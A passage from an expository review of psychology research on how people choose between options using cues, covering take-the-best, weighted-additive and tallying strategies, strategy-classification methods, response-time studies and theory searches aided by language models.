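| Pair 3 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | A | B (1.39 against 1.95) | B |

Nobody applies a strategy flawlessly, so researchers assume that each person departs from their strategy at a constant rate ε on every kind of pair. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer set out a method of this kind in 2003. If a strategy gives a definite answer, the person chooses it with probability 1 − ε. If the strategy only allows a guess, either choice has probability ½. The probability of a person's whole set of choices is then

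L = (1 − ε)^m × ε^k × (½)^g

where m is the number of choices that match the strategy, k the number that depart from it, and g the number on which the strategy guesses. Researchers calculate L for each strategy with the error rate that fits best, which is k/(m + k), and assign the person to the strategy with the highest L. They cap the error rate, at .5 or lower, because someone who departs from a strategy more often than not is hardly using it.

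In a hypothetical experiment, Anna sees each pair ten times, with different company names, and picks option A nine times on Pair 1, eight times on Pair 2 and seven times on Pair 3. Her choices differ from TTB's predictions on 6 of 30 trials, an error rate of .20. They differ from WADD's predictions on 16 of 30 trials and from tallying's on 16 of 20, so neither strategy predicts her choices better than a coin toss. Her choices are about 300 times more likely under TTB than under coin tossing, and a researcher would classify her as a TTB user.

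Ben picks option A every time on Pair 1, five times on Pair 2 and never on Pair 3. WADD fits him best of the three strategies, with five departures. But all five are on Pair 2, while a constant error rate would have spread them over the three pairs. If Ben gave the cues weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, WADD would predict a tie on Pair 2 and match his other 20 choices. Adding this version of WADD to the list makes his choices about 700 times more likely than they are under the log-odds version. The method can only find the best strategy among those the researcher includes.

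A single problem with three options can separate TTB, tallying and WADD. Rydzewska, Nielek and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of aging consumers in an e-commerce product choice task*, asked 149 people in Poland to choose among three washing machines with six features. In the hardest problems, each strategy led to a different machine, and only WADD's choice counted as correct. Accuracy across the study ranged from 30%, about what guessing would achieve, to 90%, depending on age and difficulty. A wrong answer could come from TTB, tallying or a guess, so we can't identify a person's strategy from accuracy alone.

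### Paying for each cue

Many of the experiments use a stock market game, which Bröder and Newell describe in *Challenging some common beliefs* (2008), a review of their own work. Participants repeatedly choose between invented companies with four yes/no cues, such as whether turnover has grown in recent months. They can click to uncover the cue values, usually for a fee.

In a 2000 study, Bröder found that the choices of about 65% of participants fitted take-the-best when information was expensive. A follow-up experiment showed that this high share was due to the cost, not to the feedback or to seeing the cues one after another. Bröder and Newell object that people could buy the cues only in order of validity, which pushed them towards take-the-best. They also point out that nobody had calculated which strategy earned more, so people may have been reacting to high prices without considering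 whether the information was worth buying.

Newell and Shanks ran three similar experiments in 2003. People used take-the-best more when information was expensive, when they knew the cues' validities, and when the cues fully determined the right answer. But people differed greatly, and many broke its stopping rule by buying more cues after one had already distinguished between the companies they were choosing from.

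Newell, Weston and Shanks, also in 2003, set the price of cues so high that buying all of them earned less than guessing. Rieskamp (2008) describes the design in *The importance of learning when making inferences*. Each of 24 people made 180 choices between two companies, with six yes/no cues whose validities ranged from .65 to .90. Each cue cost a penny and a correct choice earned 7 pence. Someone who bought all six cues could keep at most a penny per choice, while someone who guessed without buying any would average 3.5 pence.

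Once the best cue separates two companies, buying another cue cannot raise expected earnings. The chance of a mistake is then 10%, so even perfect information would be worth only 0.7 pence, less than the price of one cue. The gain from using TTB was small, though. If the six validities are evenly spaced and each cue keeps its validity on the pairs that better cues leave undecided, a TTB user buys about two cues per choice, is right about 85% of the time and nets about 4 pence, only half a penny more than guessing.

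Newell and colleagues looked at the last 60 choices, after people had time to learn. A third of the participants always stopped at the first cue that separated the companies, and the others did so 70% of the time. Based on both search and choices, the researchers classified 11 people as using take-the-best, 9 as weighing the evidence and 4 as choosing at random. So fewer than half were classified as using take-the-best, even where it earned the most. In the second experiment, 38% of people kept buying a useless cue.

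People may also search in a different order from the one TTB prescribes. In 2004, Newell, Tim Rakow, Weston and Shanks let people buy cues in any order. With enough practice, people tended to order the cues by success, which is how often someone would be right if they used that cue alone and guessed whenever it did not separate the options:

success = d × v + (1 − d)/2

where d is the discrimination rate and v the validity. For German cities, the national-capital cue has a perfect validity but a success of only .51, while the soccer cue has a success of .61. Someone who pays for each cue has good reason to start with soccer, so these people broke TTB's search rule sensibly.

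### Payoffs, intelligence and distraction

In a 2003 study, Bröder dealt with the worry about high prices by keeping the price of information the same and changing how much the companies paid. A compensatory strategy earned more in versions of the game where the extra cues improved choices enough to cover their cost, and TTB earned more in the others. Most people used the strategy that paid better in their version.

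Bröder and Newell combine this study with related ones, for a total of 11 groups new to the task. The share of TTB users rose with TTB's payoff relative to WADD's (a correlation of .83). Since the price of a cue was constant, this is good evidence that people respond to a strategy's payoff and not only to the price of cues. But in every group a sizeable minority used the less profitable strategy. The researchers tested whether 15 personality traits could explain these differences in strategy use and found no link.

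Bröder and Newell report that people with less mental capacity used take-the-best (TTB) less often, although they should use it more if people choose it to save mental effort. In games where TTB earned more, participants who used it scored slightly higher on an intelligence test than those who used compensatory strategies. In another experiment, where TTB had a slight payoff advantage, half of the participants had to count how often the number nine came up in a stream of digits while they chose between companies. Of those who were counting, 26% used TTB, compared with 60% of those without the extra task.

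Bröder and Newell conclude that weighing a few yes/no cues on a screen takes little effort and that the hard part is working out which strategy works best. If so, distracted people would stay with their first inclination, which in this game is usually to use all the information. Distraction may also have made people's choices more erratic. The researchers put everyone who did not use take-the-best into one of several compensatory categories, so erratic choices were more likely to be classified as compensatory. The intelligence result points the same way and does not depend on distraction.

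Time pressure affects people more predictably. In 1999, Jörg Rieskamp and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people under time pressure looked up less information and more often compared companies cue by cue, as users of take-the-best would. In 2008 they also found more noncompensatory choices under time pressure. Bröder and Newell do not consider the 1999 result strong evidence that people choose strategies wisely, because time pressure can force anyone to cut the search short.

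### Cues from memory, in plain view and in duplicate

Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed take-the-best for people who retrieve facts from memory. Bröder and Schiffer tested this with an invented criminal case. Participants first memorized details about suspects, such as their clothes. They then learned what witnesses had reported, which told them how much each detail mattered, and judged which of two suspects was more likely to be the culprit. Pachur (2022) reports in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens* that 44% of people used take-the-best when they had to recall the details, compared with 20% when the details were on the screen.

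A distracting task reduced the use of take-the-best (TTB) in the stock market game but increased it when people had to recall the cues. In one recall experiment, 72% of people used TTB under a heavy memory load, compared with 56% without it. Recalling cues takes more effort than weighing cues shown on a screen, so people who are short of mental capacity save the most effort by recalling fewer cues. People also used TTB less when they had memorized pictures instead of words. Later work by Platzer and Bröder attributed this to how noticeable the details were, which affected how much effort it took to recall them.

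When all the cues are free and in view, most studies find few people using take-the-best, but the share of people using noncompensatory strategies ranged from 0% to 81% across the studies Pachur reviewed. The studies with low shares typically showed people few cues and marked every positive value with the same symbol. Those with high shares usually had many cues with different symbols. Pachur suspected that people can take in up to about four marks at a glance but have to count larger numbers one by one.

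Pachur ran two experiments to test Bröder and Newell's conclusion that weighing cues takes little effort, varying the number of cues and the symbols. More people used a noncompensatory strategy with eight cues than with four, while the symbols made no difference. With eight cues, people who used a compensatory strategy were rather slow and made many mistakes. The conclusion therefore probably holds only for short lists of cues, a limit Bröder and Newell had suggested themselves.

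Cues can also be less useful because they repeat each other. In an earlier example, following the majority of three independent cues raised accuracy from 80% to 84.5%. If the second cue always agreed with the first, the majority would always match the first cue, and checking the others would not improve accuracy. In 2007, Anja Dieckmann and Rieskamp found that people used TTB more when cues overlapped heavily, so the information they ignored would probably not have changed their answer. People also used TTB more when cues cost money.

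### Learning which strategy pays

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people learn from experience which strategy to use. In their theory, strategy selection learning, each strategy i has an expectancy q(i), a running score of how well it has paid. The chance of using a strategy is its share of the total:

p(i) = q(i) / (sum of q over all strategies)

Before the first choice, the score is

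q(i) = payoff for a correct choice × w × β(i)

where β(i) is the person's initial preference for the strategy and w sets how much experience it takes to change that preference. The preferences add up to 1. After each choice, the strategy the person used gains whatever it earned:

new q(i) = old q(i) + payoff

The other scores stay the same. A person who has selected a strategy departs from it by mistake at a constant rate, as in the classification method.

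Rieskamp fitted the theory to the 180 choices in the experiment by Newell and colleagues. On average, w was 18 and the initial preference for TTB was .41. With 7 pence for a correct choice, the scores start at about 52 for TTB and 74 for WADD, so a person uses TTB 41% of the time at first. Ignoring the money spent on cues, four correct choices with TTB and none with WADD raise TTB's score to 80 and its share of choices to 52%. After 20 such choices, its share is 72%.

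Researchers cannot see which strategy someone used, so the theory credits a strategy when its answer matches the person's choice. If both strategies match, the theory divides the payoff between them in proportion to their current scores. The ratio between the scores stays the same, so people learn nothing about which strategy is better from pairs on which both agree. These pairs also slow later learning, because they raise both scores and so each new payoff changes the ratio less.

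The fit confirmed that people changed strategy during the experiment. WADD predicted their choices better at first and TTB better at the end. The theory tracked this change well, though it predicted faster early learning than occurred. It assigned an average probability of .71 to the choices people made, compared with .50 for random guessing. But it had three adjustable parameters per person and predicted each choice from that person's earlier ones, so it would also fit someone who simply kept repeating their earlier choices.

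Rieskamp argues that these results count against the older view that people weigh the costs and benefits of each strategy in advance. If they did, they should have bought few cues from the start, because the prices were obvious. But participants did not know which cues were best until, after 60 choices, the researchers told them the ranking. Buying extra cues early on could have been a reasonable way to find out, and the strongest shift to TTB came after they learned the ranking.

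Rieskamp and Otto's own experiments offer clearer support. People initially preferred to weigh all the cues. Those in a noncompensatory environment gradually moved to TTB, while those in a compensatory environment adopted WADD. The theory predicted people's choices with an average probability of .74 to .79. In a 2013 reanalysis, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues found that a mixture of TTB and WADD described people in the noncompensatory environment better than TTB alone, which means many of them had not switched completely.

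### When habits outlast their usefulness

In 2006, Bröder and Schiffer studied what happens when the best strategy changes. Participants made 160 choices among three companies' shares. Each cue value they looked up reduced their gain by 4%, so looking up all 12 reduced it by 48%. For half of the participants, the environment changed after 80 choices from one that favoured TTB to one that favoured WADD, or the other way round. The table gives Rieskamp's reanalysis, which assigned everyone to either TTB or WADD.

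| | Strategy that pays | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| First half | TTB | 79% |
| First half | WADD | 58% |
| Second half, no change | TTB | 77% |
| Second half, no change | WADD | 70% |
| Second half, changed from WADD | TTB | 65% |
| Second half, changed from TTB | WADD | 27% |

Most people who had learned that take-the-best was profitable kept using it after it stopped being so. Some had received a hint about the change, but it hardly helped. Bröder and Schiffer suggest that people think about which strategy to use only when the task is new, then follow the chosen strategy out of habit. Decision times fit this explanation, since they fell after the first 10 to 20 choices and did not rise again when the environment changed.

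Rieskamp attributes people's persistence with take-the-best (TTB) to learning alone. After 80 choices, TTB has built up a high score, and someone who rarely uses the weighted additive strategy (WADD) rarely finds out that it now pays more. But this explanation predicts too much persistence. In a simulation with the fitted numbers, WADD became the more likely strategy only about 100 choices after the end of the experiment. People were already shifting during the experiment, so Rieskamp considered a version of the theory in which people gradually forget old payoffs.

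### Knowing the ranking or only the directions

People in these experiments usually adapted within dozens of choices, but strategy selection learning has to start over with each new kind of problem. Marcel Binz, Samuel Gershman, Eric Schulz and Dominik Endres tried to explain how people could choose a suitable strategy immediately. Their model in *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* learns to decide by one reason when given the ranking of the cues, to give the cues equal weight when given only their directions, and to give them different weights when given neither.

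The model is a neural network that Binz and colleagues trained on a large number of small tasks. In each task, it makes ten choices between two options with four numerical cues, and after each choice it learns which option was better. The importance of the cues changes from task to task. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

prediction error + β × description length

The description length is the number of bits needed to store the network's procedure for working out the weights. The parameter β, which is unrelated to the initial preferences in the learning theory, sets the penalty for each bit. When β is zero, the network learns to make the best use of all the cues. A higher β makes it learn a simpler procedure.

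Binz and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal the resulting weights were. With four cues, it ranges from 0, when all weights are equal, to .75, when one cue has all the weight. Networks penalized for using bits ended up near the maximum when the cues were ranked by importance and near zero when the direction of every cue was known. Without the penalty, the network leaned towards these simple rules only in the first few choices and later weighed several cues. Knowing the ranking was therefore not enough on its own to produce consistent one-reason decisions.

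Three experiments with students in Marburg tested the predictions. The students guessed which of two aliens would win a sports competition, based on numbers for invented attributes. Each student completed 30 tasks of ten choices and received feedback on every choice. They could look at the attributes for free.

| What the students knew | Attributes | Students | Correct choices | Best-fitting strategy |
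|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking | 4 | 28 | 68% | One cue: 23 students |
| The directions | 4 | 24 | 74% | Equal weighting: all 24 |
| Neither | 2 | 27 | 72% | The network model, weighing the cues: 22 |

These results are among the best evidence that people use one-reason rules even when information is free and in plain view and there is no deadline. The students did not improve or change strategies from task to task, which suggests that they arrived with suitable strategies instead of learning them during the experiment.

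But unlike in the usual test of TTB, students who knew the ranking did not know whether a high value on an attribute was good or bad. They had to learn this from at most nine earlier choices, which is much easier for one attribute than for four. Someone using TTB to compare cities knows both the ranking and the directions, and none of the three experiments covers that case. The students also saw the attributes listed from most to least important, which may have drawn attention to the top row. And as in the contests with numerical cues, the best attribute almost always separated the options, so there was almost no step-by-step search to observe.

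In the experiment without any hints, Binz and colleagues first used four cues, and many students performed at or close to chance. They then cut the number to two, which makes weighing easy. Support for the prediction that people weigh cues when they know neither the ranking nor the directions therefore comes mainly from a very small problem.

### Training the model on everyday problems

The network's strategies depend on its training tasks, which Binz and colleagues had invented. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) tried to make the tasks more realistic. They asked a large language model, Claude 2, to name everyday quantities that predict one another and fill in plausible numbers. This produced about 7,000 tasks for each of the three conditions. They trained a network on these tasks and called it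 ecologically rational meta-learned inference (ERMI).

ERMI's weights followed the same order as before. The average Gini coefficient was .34 when the ranking was known, .07 when the directions were known and .18 when neither was. Jagadish and colleagues describe the first result as one-reason decision making, but .34 is well below the four-cue maximum of .75. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give a coefficient of .25, and weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 would give .38. So ERMI relied more on the top cue when the ranking was known, but on average it still gave the other cues considerable weight.

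ERMI also best accounted for people's choices in the two Marburg experiments without hints. Jagadish and colleagues estimated that it best described 73% of people when there were two attributes and 63% when there were four. Its rivals were the single-cue rule, equal weighting, an ordinary neural network and a network trained on invented tasks. Jagadish and colleagues did not include the model with limited resources that Binz and colleagues had proposed, and they did not test ERMI on the choices of students who knew the ranking or the directions. The results therefore support the idea that people are tuned to the kinds of problems they usually meet. They are weaker evidence about one-reason rules, and they leave open whether people also need to save mental effort.

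### How the list of strategies affects the results

The experiment on changing environments shows how much the classification depends on which candidate strategies are included. Bröder and Schiffer originally included several compensatory strategies. They found that people who had learned to weigh the cues were the most reluctant to change and did not move to TTB when it became the better strategy. Rieskamp reanalysed the same choices with only one version of WADD and found that 65% of these people did move to TTB, while those who had started with TTB persisted with it. As Rieskamp points out, including several versions of WADD gives it more chances to fit. But leaving them out can misclassify people who weigh the cues in an unexpected way, like Ben in the earlier example.

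The same problem affects the Marburg experiments. The count of 23 one-cue users out of 28 comes from a comparison that left out the network model. When Binz and colleagues included that model, it described 12 of the 28 students better than the single-cue rule did. These students behaved as if they had more mental resources and used more complex strategies. The network model could adapt to each student through β, so it could fit their choices more flexibly than a fixed rule.

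Even if researchers test every candidate strategy, they cannot use choices to distinguish strategies that always lead to the same ones. In a 2007 study by Bergert and Nosofsky, people's choices implied that they gave more than half of the total weight to a single cue. Someone who weighs all the cues this way will always choose the same option as someone using take-the-best (TTB) when that cue separates the pair. Records of which cues people look up do not always distinguish the strategies either. A person using a weighted additive strategy (WADD) can buy cues in order of validity, keep a running total and stop once the remaining cues could no longer change the answer, which can look just like TTB. Bröder and Newell acknowledge that people could also make the same choices without switching strategies, through a single process in which they gather evidence until they have enough and change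 how much they require.

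## Response times and rival models of the decision process

A person who follows the best cue on one pair of options and adds up all the cues on another may have switched from TTB to WADD, or may have followed one procedure throughout and needed more evidence for the second pair. Wichary and Smolen (2016), in *Neural Underpinnings of Decision Strategy Selection*, cite Ben Newell's argument that behaviour cannot show which account is right, and they look to brain measurements instead. Other researchers have turned to response times, because reading one cue should take less time than weighing six. Glöckner, in *Investigating intuitive and deliberate processes statistically*, extended Bröder and Schiffer's classification method to use several measures of a person's behaviour, not only their choices.

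### One process with an adjustable stopping point

Lee and Cummins, in *Evidence accumulation in decision making* (2004), proposed that everyone reads the cues from most to least valid and keeps a running total of the log-odds evidence. A person stops when the total in favour of one option reaches their personal threshold. If the cues run out first, they choose the option that is ahead. Someone with a very low threshold stops at the first cue that separates the options, and so follows TTB. Someone with a threshold too high to reach reads every cue, and so follows WADD.

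Suppose four cues have log-odds weights of 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.49. Option A has only the first cue, and option B has only the second and third.

| Cues read | Evidence for A | Person with a threshold of 1 | Person with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | stops and chooses A | reads on |
| 2 | 0.29 | | reads on |
| 3 | −0.56 | | reads on |
| 4 | −0.56 | | runs out of cues and chooses B |

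If A had the second cue and B did not, the total would reach 2.49 after two cues, and the second person would stop there. The same person can therefore decide quickly on one pair and weigh every cue on another while using the same decision rule. If the cues are conditionally independent, a threshold of 1 amounts to being 73% sure and a threshold of 2 to being 88% sure. *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making* (2008) explains differences in how much information people collect by the level of confidence each person wants.

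Lee and Cummins trained people with feedback and then tested them, without feedback, on pairs for which TTB and weighing give different answers. In *Adjusting the Spanner*, Newell, Collins and Lee (2007) repeated the design with 47 students in Sydney, who learned to spot members of a secret society by six items of clothing. The 16 possible members form 120 pairs, and the researchers left the one pair on which TTB and weighing disagree out of training, so the students could not learn from the feedback which strategy was better. The students then judged five new pairs several times each, both as lists of words and as pictures.

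Twelve students followed take-the-best (TTB) with both words and pictures, and eight weighed the cues in both formats. Nine followed TTB in one format and weighed the cues in the other, and 18 had no consistent pattern. The assumption that everyone used TTB predicted 53% of the choices, and the assumption that everyone weighed the cues predicted 46%. The threshold model predicted 70% when each group of students kept one threshold for both formats, and 87% when the thresholds could differ between words and pictures. In the 2004 experiment, it had predicted 84.5%.

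These figures show that most people are consistent, but they are weak evidence for a threshold. In all five test pairs, one woman had the best cue and the other had the second and third best. A student's only options were to stop at the first cue or to read on and change their mind, so the threshold model predicts the same choices as a theory in which some people use TTB and others use WADD. The threshold model's main attraction is that it works without an account of how people pick a strategy.

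Wichary and Smolen describe another way that one process could produce both patterns. In their model, people always compute a weighted sum, and stress or excitement exaggerates the differences between the weights. Once the weights become noncompensatory, the weighted sum leads to the same choices as TTB. In an earlier experiment by Wichary and other colleagues, people who saw disturbing pictures searched for less information and concentrated on the most important cue.

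### Weighing at a glance

Payne and colleagues thought that people simplify under time pressure because weighing takes too many steps. Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-Reason Decision Making Based on Automatic Processing*, suspected that Mouselab was the cause, since opening boxes one at a time slows down anyone who wants all the information. They ran one experiment with all the information in view, one with Mouselab under various time limits, and one with more complex problems. When people did not have to open boxes, they made the choices WADD prescribes extremely quickly.

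The two psychologists offered an explanation in *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks* (2008). In their parallel constraint satisfaction model, every cue and every option is a node in a small network. A source node with a constant activation of 1 feeds each cue through a link whose strength reflects the cue's validity. Cues have positive links to the options they favour and negative links to the others, and the two options have a strong negative link to each other. All the nodes change at the same time, over and over, until the network settles. If a node's input is positive,

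new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + input × (1 − old activation)

where the input is the sum of the activations of the connected nodes, each multiplied by the strength of its link. If the input is negative, the last bracket becomes (old activation + 1), which keeps every activation between −1 and 1. The decay is usually .05. The person chooses the option with the higher activation in the settled network.

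Suppose cue 1 has a link of .30 to the source and favours option A, while cue 2 has a link of .20 and favours option B. All the links between cues and options have a strength of .10, positive or negative. After one round, the cues have activations of .30 and .20. After two, option A has an activation of .01 and option B has −.01. From then on, the options also influence the cues. In the third round, A's small lead raises the input to cue 1 from .300 to .302 and lowers the input to cue 2 from .200 to .198, which widens A's lead further. The decision process therefore strengthens cues that support the leading option and weakens cues that oppose it.

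Because of this feedback, the network model predicts that a cue's perceived validity shifts while a person decides, whereas in TTB and ordinary WADD it stays the same. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2008) tested this in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks* by asking people to rate the validity of several cues, think about a pair of cities without choosing, and then rate the cues again. The ratings shifted as the model predicts. Legal decisions show similar shifts. The psychologist Dan Simon found that people are unaware of them, that they usually fade after a while, and that they shrink when people are told to consider the opposite position.

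Glöckner and Betsch also measured how long people took to judge which of two German cities was larger, using three or six cues in plain view. The researchers did not tell people how valid the cues were, and asked them to decide well but as quickly as possible. Most people's choices fitted a weighted rule better than TTB, equal weighting or guessing. With six cues, the median decision took less than three seconds. People took longer and felt less confident when a minor cue contradicted the more important ones. A person using TTB would never reach that cue, so it should not affect their speed or confidence.

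People's slower responses when cues conflict are evidence against TTB with a fixed stopping rule, but not against Lee and Cummins's model, because a person with a fairly high threshold also has to read more cues then. Glöckner and Betsch later found better evidence against people reading cues one at a time. An additional cue could make people faster if it agreed with the others, although it gave them more to read.

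The network model allows for simple rules in the search for information. Glöckner and Betsch hold that people deliberately choose what to look up, depending on the situation, and that the same automatic process then combines whatever they find. By this account, people who opened only the top row in Mouselab searched frugally but still combined information through that process. Glöckner, Hilbig and Jekel (2014), in *What is adaptive about adaptive decision making?*, developed the model in full as an alternative to theories in which people have several strategies.

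### Following one attribute at random

Response times have also favoured one-reason decisions. In 2007, Bryan Bergert and Robert Nosofsky had people learn from feedback which of two pictured insects was more poisonous. A looser version of TTB, in which people draw their first cue at random but are more likely to draw an important one, described them better than a weighted rule did. Most people relied almost entirely on one cue. If they had added up the cues, their response times should have depended on how far apart the two insects were in total evidence, but they did not.

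Atun, de Gardelle and Usher (2026), in *Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions*, asked whether such a process could also explain results that seem to show weighing. In their task, two job candidates have ratings from 1 to 9 on three, four or five attributes, and the screen shows the importance of each attribute. With three attributes, the weights are 3, 2 and 1. In their single-attribute model, a person picks the candidate who scores higher on one attribute, using the first attribute on half of the choices, the second on a third and the third on a sixth. Over many choices, this person appears to give the attributes weights of 3, 2 and 1. The researchers simulated choices made with this strategy and with WADD, and a regression recovered the same weights for both.

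The two kinds of people differ in accuracy, or how often they pick the candidate with the higher weighted average. If rating differences roughly follow a normal distribution, someone who used only the first attribute would be right about 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the second and 59% for the third. Someone who used one attribute at a time, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight, would be right about 72% of the time. In Atun and colleagues' simulations, the highest accuracy for this strategy was 73% with three attributes, 69% with four and 67% with five. Anyone who does clearly better must be using more than one randomly chosen attribute.

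A revised version of the model is harder to reject. In it, a person uses an attribute only if the candidates differ on it by at least a set number of points, and otherwise draws another attribute. With a minimum difference of 3 points, average accuracy rose to 83%, 80% and 77%. With three attributes, accuracy over 150 choices could reach almost 90% by chance, so accuracy alone no longer rules the model out for most people.

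Response times can still separate the models. The table shows two pairs of candidates that Atun and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Attribute | Weight | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted average | | 5.00 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.33 |

A is a third of a point ahead in both pairs, so a person who weighs everything should find them equally hard. A person who looks at a single attribute sees a difference of 4 or 6 points in the first pair and 2 points or none in the second, so they should decide faster on the first pair. Atun and colleagues call the spread of the differences polarization, which is 12 in pair 1 (from +6 to −6) and 4 in pair 2 (from +2 to −2). To predict response times, they assumed that noisy evidence builds up to a limit, and builds up faster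 when the difference a person is looking at is larger. With three attributes, the correlation between polarization and response time was −.18 for simulated single-attribute users and .01 for simulated WADD users. Requiring a minimum difference did not remove the negative correlation, because people then have to draw more attributes when polarization is low.

In the main experiment, 54 people in Paris each made 450 choices, with a limit of 3 to 5 seconds per choice. They were right 84% of the time and took about 1.5 seconds per choice. The researchers counted people as weighing if they sided with WADD on more than half of the pairs where TTB and WADD disagreed.

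| Attributes | People counted as weighing | Of these, too accurate for any version of the single-attribute model | Correlation of polarization and response time among the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37 of 54 | 16 | .05 |
| 4 | 37 of 54 | 9 | .01 |
| 5 | 34 of 54 | 13 | −.02 |

The correlations are close to zero, as they should be if these people weighed all the attributes. Their response times depended instead on the difference between the two weighted averages. Their confidence also fell slightly as polarization rose, whereas someone looking at a single attribute should be more confident when the difference on it is large. This is good evidence that the people classified as weighing the attributes did weigh them, and within a second or two.

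The evidence is weaker on how many people weigh. A person who sided with WADD on 51% of the disputed pairs counted as weighing, and participants on average sided with it on only 62% of those pairs with three attributes and 56% with five. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 63 people in another country, 51% of them counted as weighing with three attributes and 40% with four. The response times again showed no sign of the single-attribute model, but there was no longer a clear majority for weighing.

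People classified as TTB users did not completely ignore the minor attributes either. They mostly chose as TTB prescribes, but they were slower and less confident when the minor attributes contradicted the first one, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the difference on the first attribute.

### Why the response times disagree

Atun and colleagues attribute the conflict with Bergert and Nosofsky's result to differences between the tasks. Bergert and Nosofsky's participants had to find out which cues mattered, and during training TTB and weighing always gave the same answer, so someone who had found one good cue had no reason to learn about the others. The cues were also parts of a picture, each with its own shape or texture, and took only two values. In the job-candidate task, people could see the weights and compare numbers, and they could easily see that a large difference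 on a minor attribute might outweigh a small one on an important attribute. The two experiments differ in at least four ways, and nobody has varied these one at a time to find out which matters.

The job-candidate data also bear on Lee and Cummins's model, in which people read attributes in order of importance and stop when they have enough evidence. If the model is right, people who stop early should decide faster, but the people counted as TTB users were no faster than those who weighed the attributes. On disputed pairs, choices that agree with TTB should also take less time than choices that agree with WADD, because they rest on less evidence. Only the TTB users in the first experiment showed this difference. Atun and colleagues conclude that TTB users may read attributes one by one but that weighers probably take them all in together.

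Comparing the two groups' speeds is a crude test, though, because using one cue can take longer than using several. In *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, people learned to apply either TTB or tallying to predict which of two countries would have the higher gross domestic product. TTB took them longer, and time pressure impaired their use of it more. A person using TTB has to find the best cue that separates the countries and ignore everything else on the screen, which takes attention. When the researchers changed the display to make that cue easier to find, TTB became the easier rule.

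Response times also depend on whether people recall the cues or see them on the screen. In *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions*, participants had to recall the cues. TTB users were faster on average than people who weighed the cues, as expected if recalling each cue takes time. They were slower only in a condition with pictures whose most noticeable details were not the most valid ones. It therefore seems more plausible that people consider cues one by one when they retrieve them from memory, and take them in together when all the cues are on the screen.

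### Automated searches for a better theory

The models so far came from researchers who favoured one kind of process. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system of language models that searches for theories automatically. It starts with two theories, each written as a short computer program that makes choices. The system designs an experiment for which the two programs predict different choices, recruits people online, compares their choices with the predictions, rewrites the theory that did worse, and repeats the process. In trial runs on simulated choices, AutoCog could recover TTB, WADD and tallying without starting from them, though less well when the choices were noisy.

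In the first run with people, the options were products with good or bad ratings from experts of stated reliability. AutoCog started from TTB and WADD and ran ten studies with 25 people each, 250 in all. The theory that did best is a version of WADD in which each cue's weight is its validity raised to a power:

weight = validity^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) differs from person to person. The table shows what it does to four validities that an older experiment had used.

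| Exponent | Weight for .9 | Weight for .8 | Weight for .7 | Weight for .6 | Leads to the same choices as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | tallying |
| 1 | .90 | .80 | .70 | .60 | WADD with validities as weights |
| 2 | .81 | .64 | .49 | .36 | WADD with steeper weights |
| 5 | .59 | .33 | .17 | .08 | TTB |

With an exponent of 5, the weights are steep enough to be noncompensatory.

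Jagadish and colleagues scored each theory by comparing the share of people who chose the second product in each pair with the share the theory predicted. By the end, the power-function theory was typically off by about 10 percentage points. AutoCog's other surviving theory, in which each person switches at random between TTB and a form of WADD, was off by about 22 points. The power function also did better on the older experiment, which was not used in the search. It was off by about 19 points there, compared with 23 for WADD and 28 for TTB and for tallying.

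The result favours a single formula over random switching, but only as a summary of people's choices. The scores average over the people in a study, and the formula can describe a group in which some use tallying, some WADD and some TTB as people with different exponents. The formula also does not identify how anyone reaches a decision. A person with an exponent of 5 might add up very unequal weights or read one cue and stop, and AutoCog collected no response times that could distinguish the two. It also drew each theory's settings from preset ranges instead of fitting them to the data, so a theory could lose because its ranges were poor.

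In a second run, the experts gave graded ratings, for example from 0 to 5, and AutoCog started from TTB and tallying. It dropped both within two rounds and then explored only versions of WADD. In the winning theory, each extra rating point is worth less than the one before. If value grew with the square root of the rating, for instance, going from 0 to 1 would add 1.00 and going from 4 to 5 would add only 0.24. A rival theory, in which people treat each rating as either good enough or not, had the same average error. The researchers preferred the winning theory because the rival predicted a near-even split on more than half of the pairs.

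They then registered three predictions in advance and tested them on new participants:

- On pairs for which the new theory and an older one disagree, people sided with the new theory on about 63% of choices against WADD, 68% against tallying and 63% against TTB.
- When one product had a one-point lead at the low end of the scale and the other had a one-point lead at the high end, 58% of choices went to the product with the low-end lead.
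- When both products' ratings rose by the same amount, the preference for the stronger product fell from 77.4% to 74.5%.

The last effect is tiny, and its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. The second also needs careful interpretation because, in the example that Jagadish and colleagues give, the low-end lead is on the first cue. A preference for that product is evidence of diminishing value only if the first cue was no more reliable than the other or the researchers balanced the positions. Still, people's choices clearly depended on the size of a lead, which TTB and tallying both ignore.

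Jagadish and colleagues note that two earlier searches independently arrived at formulas like their power function. In one, Milena Rmus and colleagues (2025) had language models write candidate programs, then fitted the programs to people's choices. The other is in the 2025 *Nature* paper by Marcel Binz and colleagues that introduced Centaur, a language model trained further on people's responses in 160 psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues asked another language model to describe people's strategy. It suggested that people count the good ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties, the combination of tallying and TTB that did so well in Hogarth and Karelaia's comparison. They then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well but this strategy did not, and replaced the strict order of the two steps with a blend of both.

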